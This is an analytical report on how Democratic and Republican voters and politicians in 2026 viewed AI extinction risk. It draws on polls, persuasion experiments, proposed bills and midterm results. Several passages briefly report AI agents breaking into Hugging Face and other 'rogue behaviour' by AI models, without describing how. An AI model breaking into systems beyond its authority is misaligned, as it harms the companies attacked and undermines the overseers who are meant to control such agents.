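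The strongest statements came in late November, after Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their newest models were too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year. Kelly, who had first focused on displaced workers, now compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted independent examiners in the companies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland said that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. He could equally have meant control over machines or control over their jobs and communities.

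Democrats then proposed much stricter laws. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs drafted another with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Lori Trahan revised a third. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although Trahan had earlier worked with Jay Obernolte on a bill that would have.

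### Democratic officials and their voters

Democratic voters were growing more worried about extinction before most of their leaders spoke about it. YouGov found that liberals' concern has risen since 2023. Except for Sanders and a few others, prominent Democrats had said little about extinction by spring 2026, so cues from party leaders can't explain much of the rise up to then, though they could have contributed to any increase in September.

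Catastrophe was still a small part of what many Democrats said about technology. The research firm Upswing studied nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible presidential candidates between January and mid-October. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled over that period, and that data centres and phone bans in schools were the most common subjects in press releases. Upswing's client, Reset Tech, campaigns for technology regulation and so benefits from evidence that the issue is growing, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the attention to phones.

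Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argues that politicians in both parties were avoiding a fight with the AI industry before the midterm elections, despite what their voters wanted. As evidence, he cites a Politico poll in which 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans said they would stop if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. The question was about what people would do after seeing such signs, so some who said they would stop may not want the government to stop AI now.

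Politicians had reason to fear the AI industry. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed an AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in the summer of 2026 after AI companies spent millions against him, according to Colvin. At a rally in a closely fought New York district that September, the Democrat Cait Conley drew cheers for promising to ban data centres but didn't directly mention AI's wider risks. Fear may not explain the omission, since opposing data centres also angers the industry. She may have chosen the subject her audience cared about most.

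The electoral calendar partly supports Wilkins's claim. Sanders, Schiff, Gallego and Murphy had won six-year terms in 2024, and Kelly, Schatz and Van Hollen did not face voters until 2028. The main exception among the senators is Ossoff, who spoke about AI at length while seeking re-election in a state that Trump had won. El-Sayed called for a halt during an equally competitive race. Fear of the industry's money probably kept some candidates quiet, but "terrified" is too strong for the party as a whole.

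### Progressives and other Democrats

There is little direct evidence on how progressive voters differ from other Democrats about the risk of extinction, because pollsters usually report results for liberals, many of whom wouldn't call themselves progressive. The differences are easier to see among politicians. Sanders wrote his bill with Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and El-Sayed also wanted to stop frontier research. Schiff, Kelly and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania preferred to let the research continue under outside supervision. Progressives may find a halt easier to support because they already distrust the companies and expect less economic benefit from the technology.

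Wiener and Bores, who are best known for laws requiring transparency and safety plans, also joined other Democratic state legislators in asking the leading laboratories to negotiate a shared limit on their pace, with outside verification. In a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, they called the rogue behaviour of AI models a "warning shot". In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic leadership, calls the potential threat from AI systems that automate AI research significant and urgent, and asks Congress to form a joint committee to address it.

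Progressive publications disagreed about the September warnings. Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026) treated Amodei's essay as another sign that Congress must act, and reported demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. *The American Prospect*, a magazine that often writes about monopoly, published Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), which argued that "mass panic" produces bad policy. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down because the companies were spending investors' money so quickly, and that coordination between the two would create a cartel.

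Wimbish and Dayen wanted the government to use existing laws. Antitrust law could deal with a cartel, and computer-crime law covers some of what happened to Hugging Face. But neither lets officials restrict a risky model before it causes harm, which is why the Trump administration resorted to export controls in June.

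## Do extinction warnings change minds or crowd out other concerns?

People who have just read that AI could cause human extinction rate the danger higher than people who haven't, and they don't consistently care less about the harm AI does now. But no published experiment appears to have shown whether Democrats and Republicans react differently to the warning, or whether the effect lasts.

A poll can't show that a warning changed anyone's mind, because the people who sought it out may already have been worried. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people either to read the warning or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. The two groups will be alike on average in party, age and everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the warning.

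A subgroup effect is the same comparison within one group, such as Republicans. To show that a warning affects the parties differently, a researcher has to compare the two effects directly. Finding a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans isn't enough, because that can easily happen by chance even if the true effects are equal.

### The test of the distraction argument

Timnit Gebru and other critics had argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology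 and gender and preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

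The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so an asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
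| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. That is equivalent to one participant in four moving up by one point. The effect is modest, but participants read only five headlines.

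In the first study, the existential headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the third. The third study's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, judging by its published p-value. If the second study was about as precise, the two results average to a fall of 0.16 points, give or take 0.2. Reading about extinction might therefore make present harms seem slightly less important, but probably by no more than 0.4 points out of 10.

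Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, notes that Hoes had called the existential fears "sci-fi doom", so the researchers' sympathy for the warnings is unlikely to explain the result.

The experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because respondents could rate every danger as highly as they liked, while a legislature has to choose which hearings to hold. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the finding as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, but not as evidence about funding or regulators'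 attention.

The main article does not report separate results for liberals and conservatives. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so others could calculate them, but even the third study was too small to provide much evidence on this. Judging by its p-values, it could reliably detect a difference between the two groups only if that difference was about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, which is larger than the average effect of the headlines.

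### Fear, hope and length

A frightening message seems to raise concern more than a hopeful one, though both can increase support for regulation. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three randomly chosen groups each read an article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One version covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

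The frightening version raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it extremely low was a third as large as in the control group. This version also increased support for a six-month pause the most.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the difference could be due to chance. They also found their article more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. Campaigners for regulation may therefore gain little by making their message as frightening as possible.

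Johanna warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences in their effects. The comparisons with the control group are more reliable. Johanna's summary doesn't give the results by party.

Very short warnings have much smaller effects. In 2021 James Bingaman and colleagues published an experiment in which some people read a single sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity", among other dangers. Support for developing AI was 55% in that group and 58% among people who read no argument. In 2023 YouGov tested quoting the open letter's argument in its pause question and found a similarly small difference.

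### The Harvard event

People who hear the argument at length may change their minds more, but the evidence for this is weaker. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. Audience questions followed.

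About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched the survey answers that 89 of them gave before and after. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the middle ranges were 20 points wide. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

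| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The fall among self-described experts reflects just two people. Agreement with the CAIS statement on extinction risk had little room to rise from 93%, and reached 96%, but the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates.

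These changes are hard to attribute to the arguments, because there was no control group. After an hour listening to Soares, people may have given higher numbers to be polite, or because the second survey made the event's aim clear. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, those who answered both would look more persuadable than the whole audience. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

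The self-selected audience is an even bigger problem for generalizing to the public, since few Americans would have started with an estimate near 50%, the audience's average. The survey didn't ask about party, and few Republicans are likely to have attended. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. They could have created a control group by moving a random half of the registrants to a later event and surveying both halves on the same night.

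### Which messages reach Republicans?

Most of the evidence broken down by party comes from advocates, who usually test which message works best and seldom include a control group. They have found that Republicans respond better to specific threats and real incidents than to predictions by AI executives.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

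Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". A theme can also rank last even if every message tested is persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article raised both concern and support for a pause, which counts against a strong version of that theory.

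The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is also weak evidence that Republicans respond to security concerns. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls on AI (72% vs. 61%) and national-security testing of advanced models (65% vs. 56%). But only the first gap is as large as the margin of error, which is about 10 points. The questions were also about different policies, so the poll can't isolate the effect of describing a danger as a security threat.

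The most direct comparison of conservatives and liberals comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a research firm looking for persuasive arguments for safety rules, ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how much they liked what they were hearing. In late July, they heard the argument that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

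In August, an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face replaced the three executives in the script. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering to participants. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They also began to mention films such as *The Terminator*, possibly because the new script included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction.

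This plausibly explains why Republicans and Democrats can both worry about loss of control while disagreeing about Amodei. But Engagious didn't test it in an experiment. It changed several parts of the script at once, didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and published no figures for the size of the effect. News about AI between the two rounds could also have made the August groups more receptive.

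The outlet that carries a warning may matter too, at least to people who distrust it. For *AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risk, surveyed 350 Americans in April 2023 before and after they read or watched one of seven news items, with 50 people for each. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, but by only 0.9 points after a Fox News article and 0.7 after a Fox News video.

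The result is weak evidence about Republicans, because the participants came from the survey panel Prolific. A reader who commented on *Paper Summary*, which describes an earlier study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory, warned that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Biden over Trump. Republicans might well have found Fox the most convincing of the seven. With only 50 people for each item, chance could also explain some of the differences.

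In their simplest tests, advocates ask people whether a message changed their minds. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports that 79% of participants in a pilot said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading. This figure probably overstates the effect, because people are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed and can usually guess which answer the researcher wants.

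### Do the effects fade or backfire?

All these studies measured opinion soon after people received the message, so none of them shows how long the effect lasts. Research on political advertising suggests that it could fade quickly. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise when its television advertisements ran in different parts of the state. The advertisements increased his support considerably, but most of the effect had disappeared within about a week.

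The effect of a warning about extinction might last longer, because people who know little about a subject may remember the first striking thing they learn about it. But YouGov found less concern about extinction nationally in November 2023 than in April, despite the CAIS statement in between. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when CAIS published the statement, then fell back. The effect of reading a warning once may fade quickly unless later news reminds people of it.

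A backlash would mean that a warning left one party's members less worried than if they had never heard it. None of these studies reports one. The conservatives in the first Engagious groups were unconvinced, which is different from becoming less worried. But an average across both parties can hide a backlash. If a warning raised concern by 12 points among Democrats and lowered it by 2 among Republicans, a study with equal numbers of each would show an average rise of 5 points.

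Experiments on other subjects suggest that the content of a warning is unlikely to cause a backlash. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections of politicians' factual claims on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and found no issue on which the correction reliably moved people's beliefs in the opposite direction. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that people of different parties who receive the same information usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. A partisan reaction to warnings about AI is more likely to come from hearing which politicians agree with the warnings.

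### What a decisive experiment would need

None of the experiments compared warnings of extinction with warnings of loss of control. Johanna's articles combined misuse with loss of control, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines concerned existential risks in general. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about extinction, loss of control, or a neutral AI topic. The three texts should be equally long and name no speaker or party, and the two warnings should cite the same evidence.

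The researcher would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and ask for their views a few weeks before the reading, so that the first survey didn't prime them. They would answer again right after reading and a month later. To test whether warnings distract from present harms such as discrimination, the researcher could ask them to divide a fixed budget between addressing those harms and preventing a loss of control.

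Three texts and two parties make six groups. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the parties in a warning's effect. Earlier answers help, because they account for some of the variation between people. If they predict the final answers as well as in the Annenberg Center's repeated interviews, where the correlation was 0.64 on whether AI would be good or bad for the country, the number needed is:

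n = (2.8 / 0.10)² × (1 − 0.64²) ≈ 463 people in each group

That comes to about 2,800 people in the final survey, or 3,700 at the start if a quarter drop out. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many, or about 14,800 at the start. Battiston and colleagues recruited 11,418 people in three countries for their experiment on AI and the economy, and Hoes and Gilardi used 10,800 across three studies. A single experiment that started with 10,800 Democrats and Republicans could detect a difference of about 6 points.

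## Does shared worry lead to shared support for slowing AI, or to votes?

Most Americans want safety rules for AI, but Republicans are less willing than Democrats to pause or slow its development. In the November 2026 midterm elections, data centres mattered to many voters, but hardly any said that AI itself decided their vote. There is no good evidence that fear of catastrophe decided any race.

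### Pausing AI

Landymore reports that in Politico's September 2026 poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters thought AI was now advanced enough that development should pause. Another 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided.

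The gap between the two groups was 14 points on pausing and 10 points on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the poll can't show that one gap is larger than the other. Some of the disagreement about pausing probably comes from disagreement about the danger. Suppose that only people who saw at least a moderate risk wanted a pause. Then 58 of every 70 worried Harris voters wanted one. If worried Trump voters had been equally willing, the share of all Trump voters in favour would have been:

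0.60 × (58 / 70) ≈ 50%

That is 6 points more than the actual 44%. By this rough estimate, differences in belief about the danger explain about 8 points of the 14-point gap, and the other 6 come from different views of what to do about it.

The gap was reversed in June 2023, when 70% of Trump voters and 57% of Biden voters told YouGov they supported a six-month pause. Support among the Democratic candidates' voters was almost the same in Politico's 2026 poll, but support among Trump voters was 26 points lower. Politico's question set no six-month limit and mentioned AI's benefits, but it is hard to see why that would put off only Trump voters. Trump's attack on the slowdown can't fully explain the change either, because in June 2026, three months before the attack, Democrats were already 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a temporary ban over no regulation.

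Republicans may also see more to lose from a pause. In May, 42% of Trump voters thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 42% thought the opposite, according to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with China highly important goals for AI policy. Democrats put more weight on the environment, which gives them another reason to slow down. A Democrat and a Republican who think catastrophe equally likely could therefore disagree about a pause.

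### Slower development and safety standards

Many people would rather slow AI development than stop it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options in September, 47% wanted companies to slow their development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate its safety. Politico's poll offered continuing as the main alternative to a pause, which may be why 48% of its respondents chose the pause. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

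In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were also more likely to think AI was developing too fast: about three-quarters thought so, compared with about half of Republicans. That gap of more than 20 points is well beyond the margin of error of about 6 points.

Democrats and Republicans agree much more about safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Most Republicans must have been in favour. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, 53% of them would still have supported the standards even if everyone who didn't was a Republican. The true share is probably much higher, since some of those who didn't must have been Democrats or independents. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 72% of each party supported a bill to require safety tests.

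Support for regulating AI extends beyond people who worry about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Safety standards can appeal to people who like AI and want it to work properly, but a pause would delay the benefits they hope for.

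Mentioning China doesn't seem to turn voters against caution. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But a supporter of light voluntary testing and a supporter of a moratorium could both favour a "careful" approach.

Democrats and Republicans can also agree that humans should control AI but disagree about specific uses. Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in March 2026, at least 9 in 10 members of each party thought a human should make the final decision on a military strike that could kill people. Yet 52% of Republicans were comfortable with the military using autonomous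 weapons, compared with 27% of Democrats.

### Misuse and autonomous AI

People's choice of remedy may also depend on which danger they have in mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI harmfully, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, at least 40% of adults, more than half of those concerned, had this worry but did not name autonomous agents as the greater danger.

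Someone who mainly fears terrorists or hackers may be satisfied with tests, security rules and criminal penalties, while someone who thinks companies can't control their systems has a stronger reason to want a halt. The greater fear of misuse could therefore help explain why safety standards are more popular than a pause, though a person could also want a pause to keep dangerous tools away from criminals.

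Voters answer differently when a pollster asks about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and 58% opposed companies building it. The firm defined the term as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, so respondents were less likely to confuse it with the administration's new name for all AI. Many voters may think misuse is the bigger problem with today's systems and loss of control the bigger problem with later ones.

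### Trust in the government and the parties

People can support regulation without trusting the government to do it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Biden was president, with answers from February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
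| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

Distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, as we would expect after a change of president. Democrats' distrust of companies rose by only 6 points. So if lost trust has made Democrats more worried about AI, lost trust in the government is a more likely cause than lost trust in companies, though the two may be linked for people who think Trump lets companies do as they please.

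Democrats still want the government to do more. In the Annenberg survey, which began on the same day as Pew's, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought it had done too little to regulate AI. Together, the two surveys imply that at least 51% of Democrats wanted more regulation from a government they didn't trust to regulate effectively. They may want Congress to pass a law that this administration would have to follow, or they may simply be criticising Trump. Quinnipiac asked about *independent* safety standards, and support for them may have been higher because respondents didn't have to trust the government.

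Neither party has earned much trust on AI. According to the Associated Press, about 4 in 10 adults in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle AI better. Six months earlier, The Washington Times (2026) had reported an NBC News poll that found a similar lack of trust in both parties.

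A poll that makes people choose between the parties gives a different impression. In April, 51% of registered voters told Fox News that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that independents preferred Democrats by 54% to 46%, and that 13% of Republicans also chose Democrats. Many respondents might have answered "neither" if they could.

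Annenberg tested how partisan the issue had become by asking whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was large, but it was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. The political scientist Matt Levendusky saw this as an opportunity for whichever party could convince the public that it had the right approach.

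### How much AI matters to voters

Measures of salience, meaning how much weight people give an issue, vary as widely as measures of belief.

| Question, 2026 | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about AI (Fox News, March) | 66% |
| Data centres were a major factor in their vote (CBS News exit polls, November) | Over half |
| AI is one of their top two issues (The Argument, June) | 6% |
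| AI is what drove their vote (Cygnal, November) | 1% |

In the Fox News poll, people could say they were concerned about as many issues as they liked. Concern about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 66%, with some of the largest increases among Democrats, liberals and voters without a degree. But AI tied with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb and ranked below nine other issues, including inflation (86%), healthcare (81%), gas prices (80%) and gun violence (69%).

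When people have to choose, AI almost disappears. In The Argument's poll, Jain reports, exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. In total, 27% thought extinction likely, so only about 2% of voters held that belief *and* ranked AI that high. The shares who gave AI priority were therefore:

Voters who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7%

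All other voters: (6 − 2) / (100 − 27) ≈ 5%

These estimates are rough because of rounding, and the first could be as high as 11%. Still, about nine in ten people who thought AI would probably end humanity ranked at least two other issues above AI, and they may have been no more likely than other people to prioritize it.

### The November elections

*What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) described the midterm results as a rebuke to the technology industry and billionaires. The best evidence for this view concerns data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio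 and Georgia.

Opposition to data centres didn't necessarily change which party people voted for. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of a local data centre backed Democrats. Many would have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. With a ballot measure, they could stop a data centre without abandoning their party, but voters had no similar choice about superintelligence in any of these contests.

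Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the exit polls to mean that data centres were a top issue for a majority. That is compatible with Cygnal's 1%, because a voter can name several major factors but only one main reason. It is also compatible with the AP Voter Poll. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in that poll called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues.

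Even if the 1% in Cygnal's poll had all switched their votes from a Republican to a Democrat because of AI, the margin between the candidates would have moved by only 2 points. Some of them must have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and others would have voted for the same party anyway. Fear of catastrophe could have decided a very close race, but there is no sign in the polls that it did.

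The Michigan Senate race was the most promising place to look for an effect on votes. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate, cited a risk of "human demise" in June, during the primary and well before the September warnings (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). He discussed the subject with students in September (Roth, 2026, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*), and his campaign's October platform begins with the attack on Hugging Face (Avachat, 2026, *AI Under Control*). El-Sayed won the election (Reason, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race*).

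El-Sayed talked about extinction in a swing state and won, but the subject may not have helped him, since Democrats also won in many places where they said little about it. His opponent, Mike Rogers, had also called for AI development to slow down, so voters who wanted a slowdown could have chosen either man. Curi (2026) writes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue but explicitly tied it to jobs and affordability, and that he attacked Rogers over support from Elon Musk.

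Other Democrats also preferred those familiar subjects. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, while warnings about AI's dangers appeared less often. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, but it makes a fair point that candidates usually test a message before spending heavily on it. If so, their choices suggest that warnings of catastrophe tested less well than messages about electricity bills, or that few campaigns tested them.

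The industry's own spending was not very successful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that political funds backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes a rival group, Public First, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Curi found that both sides' advertisements had largely avoided mentioning AI. The results therefore don't show that voters rejected the industry's argument against regulation, though some may have disliked the source of the money.

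Before the election, voters had predicted a much larger effect. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI accountability. A quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres. Voters can easily say this about a hypothetical candidate with no position on abortion, taxes or immigration, and the exit polls suggest that few Republicans switched.

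### Why so few voters make AI a priority

One explanation is that the belief is shallow. People may tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought about what that would mean for them. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. The tiny difference in priority between people who expect extinction and everyone else also fits this explanation.

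Another explanation is that people believe in the danger but don't see what can be done about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard something similar from voters, who were angry that the world was changing faster and was "less and less in their control".

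*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. They would have little reason to call it urgent if they thought nothing could help. More plausibly, they think the government could reduce the danger but don't expect either party to do it. About 6 in 10 adults trust neither party on AI or trust both equally, so the issue gives them no reason to prefer one candidate, however frightened they are.

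Distrust of the parties explains the small effect on votes better than it explains AI's low ranking in The Argument's poll. People can list AI as a top issue even if they think both parties would handle it badly, yet only about 7% of those who expected extinction did so. Shallow belief therefore probably accounts for much of the low ranking, and the lack of a clear choice between the parties probably accounts for some of the small effect on votes.

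A shallow belief can still become important quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, because polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in that year's elections. But that decision took away an existing right, and the parties clearly disagreed on abortion. The break-ins of summer 2026 harmed companies, not ordinary voters, and in Michigan both Senate candidates wanted AI to slow down.
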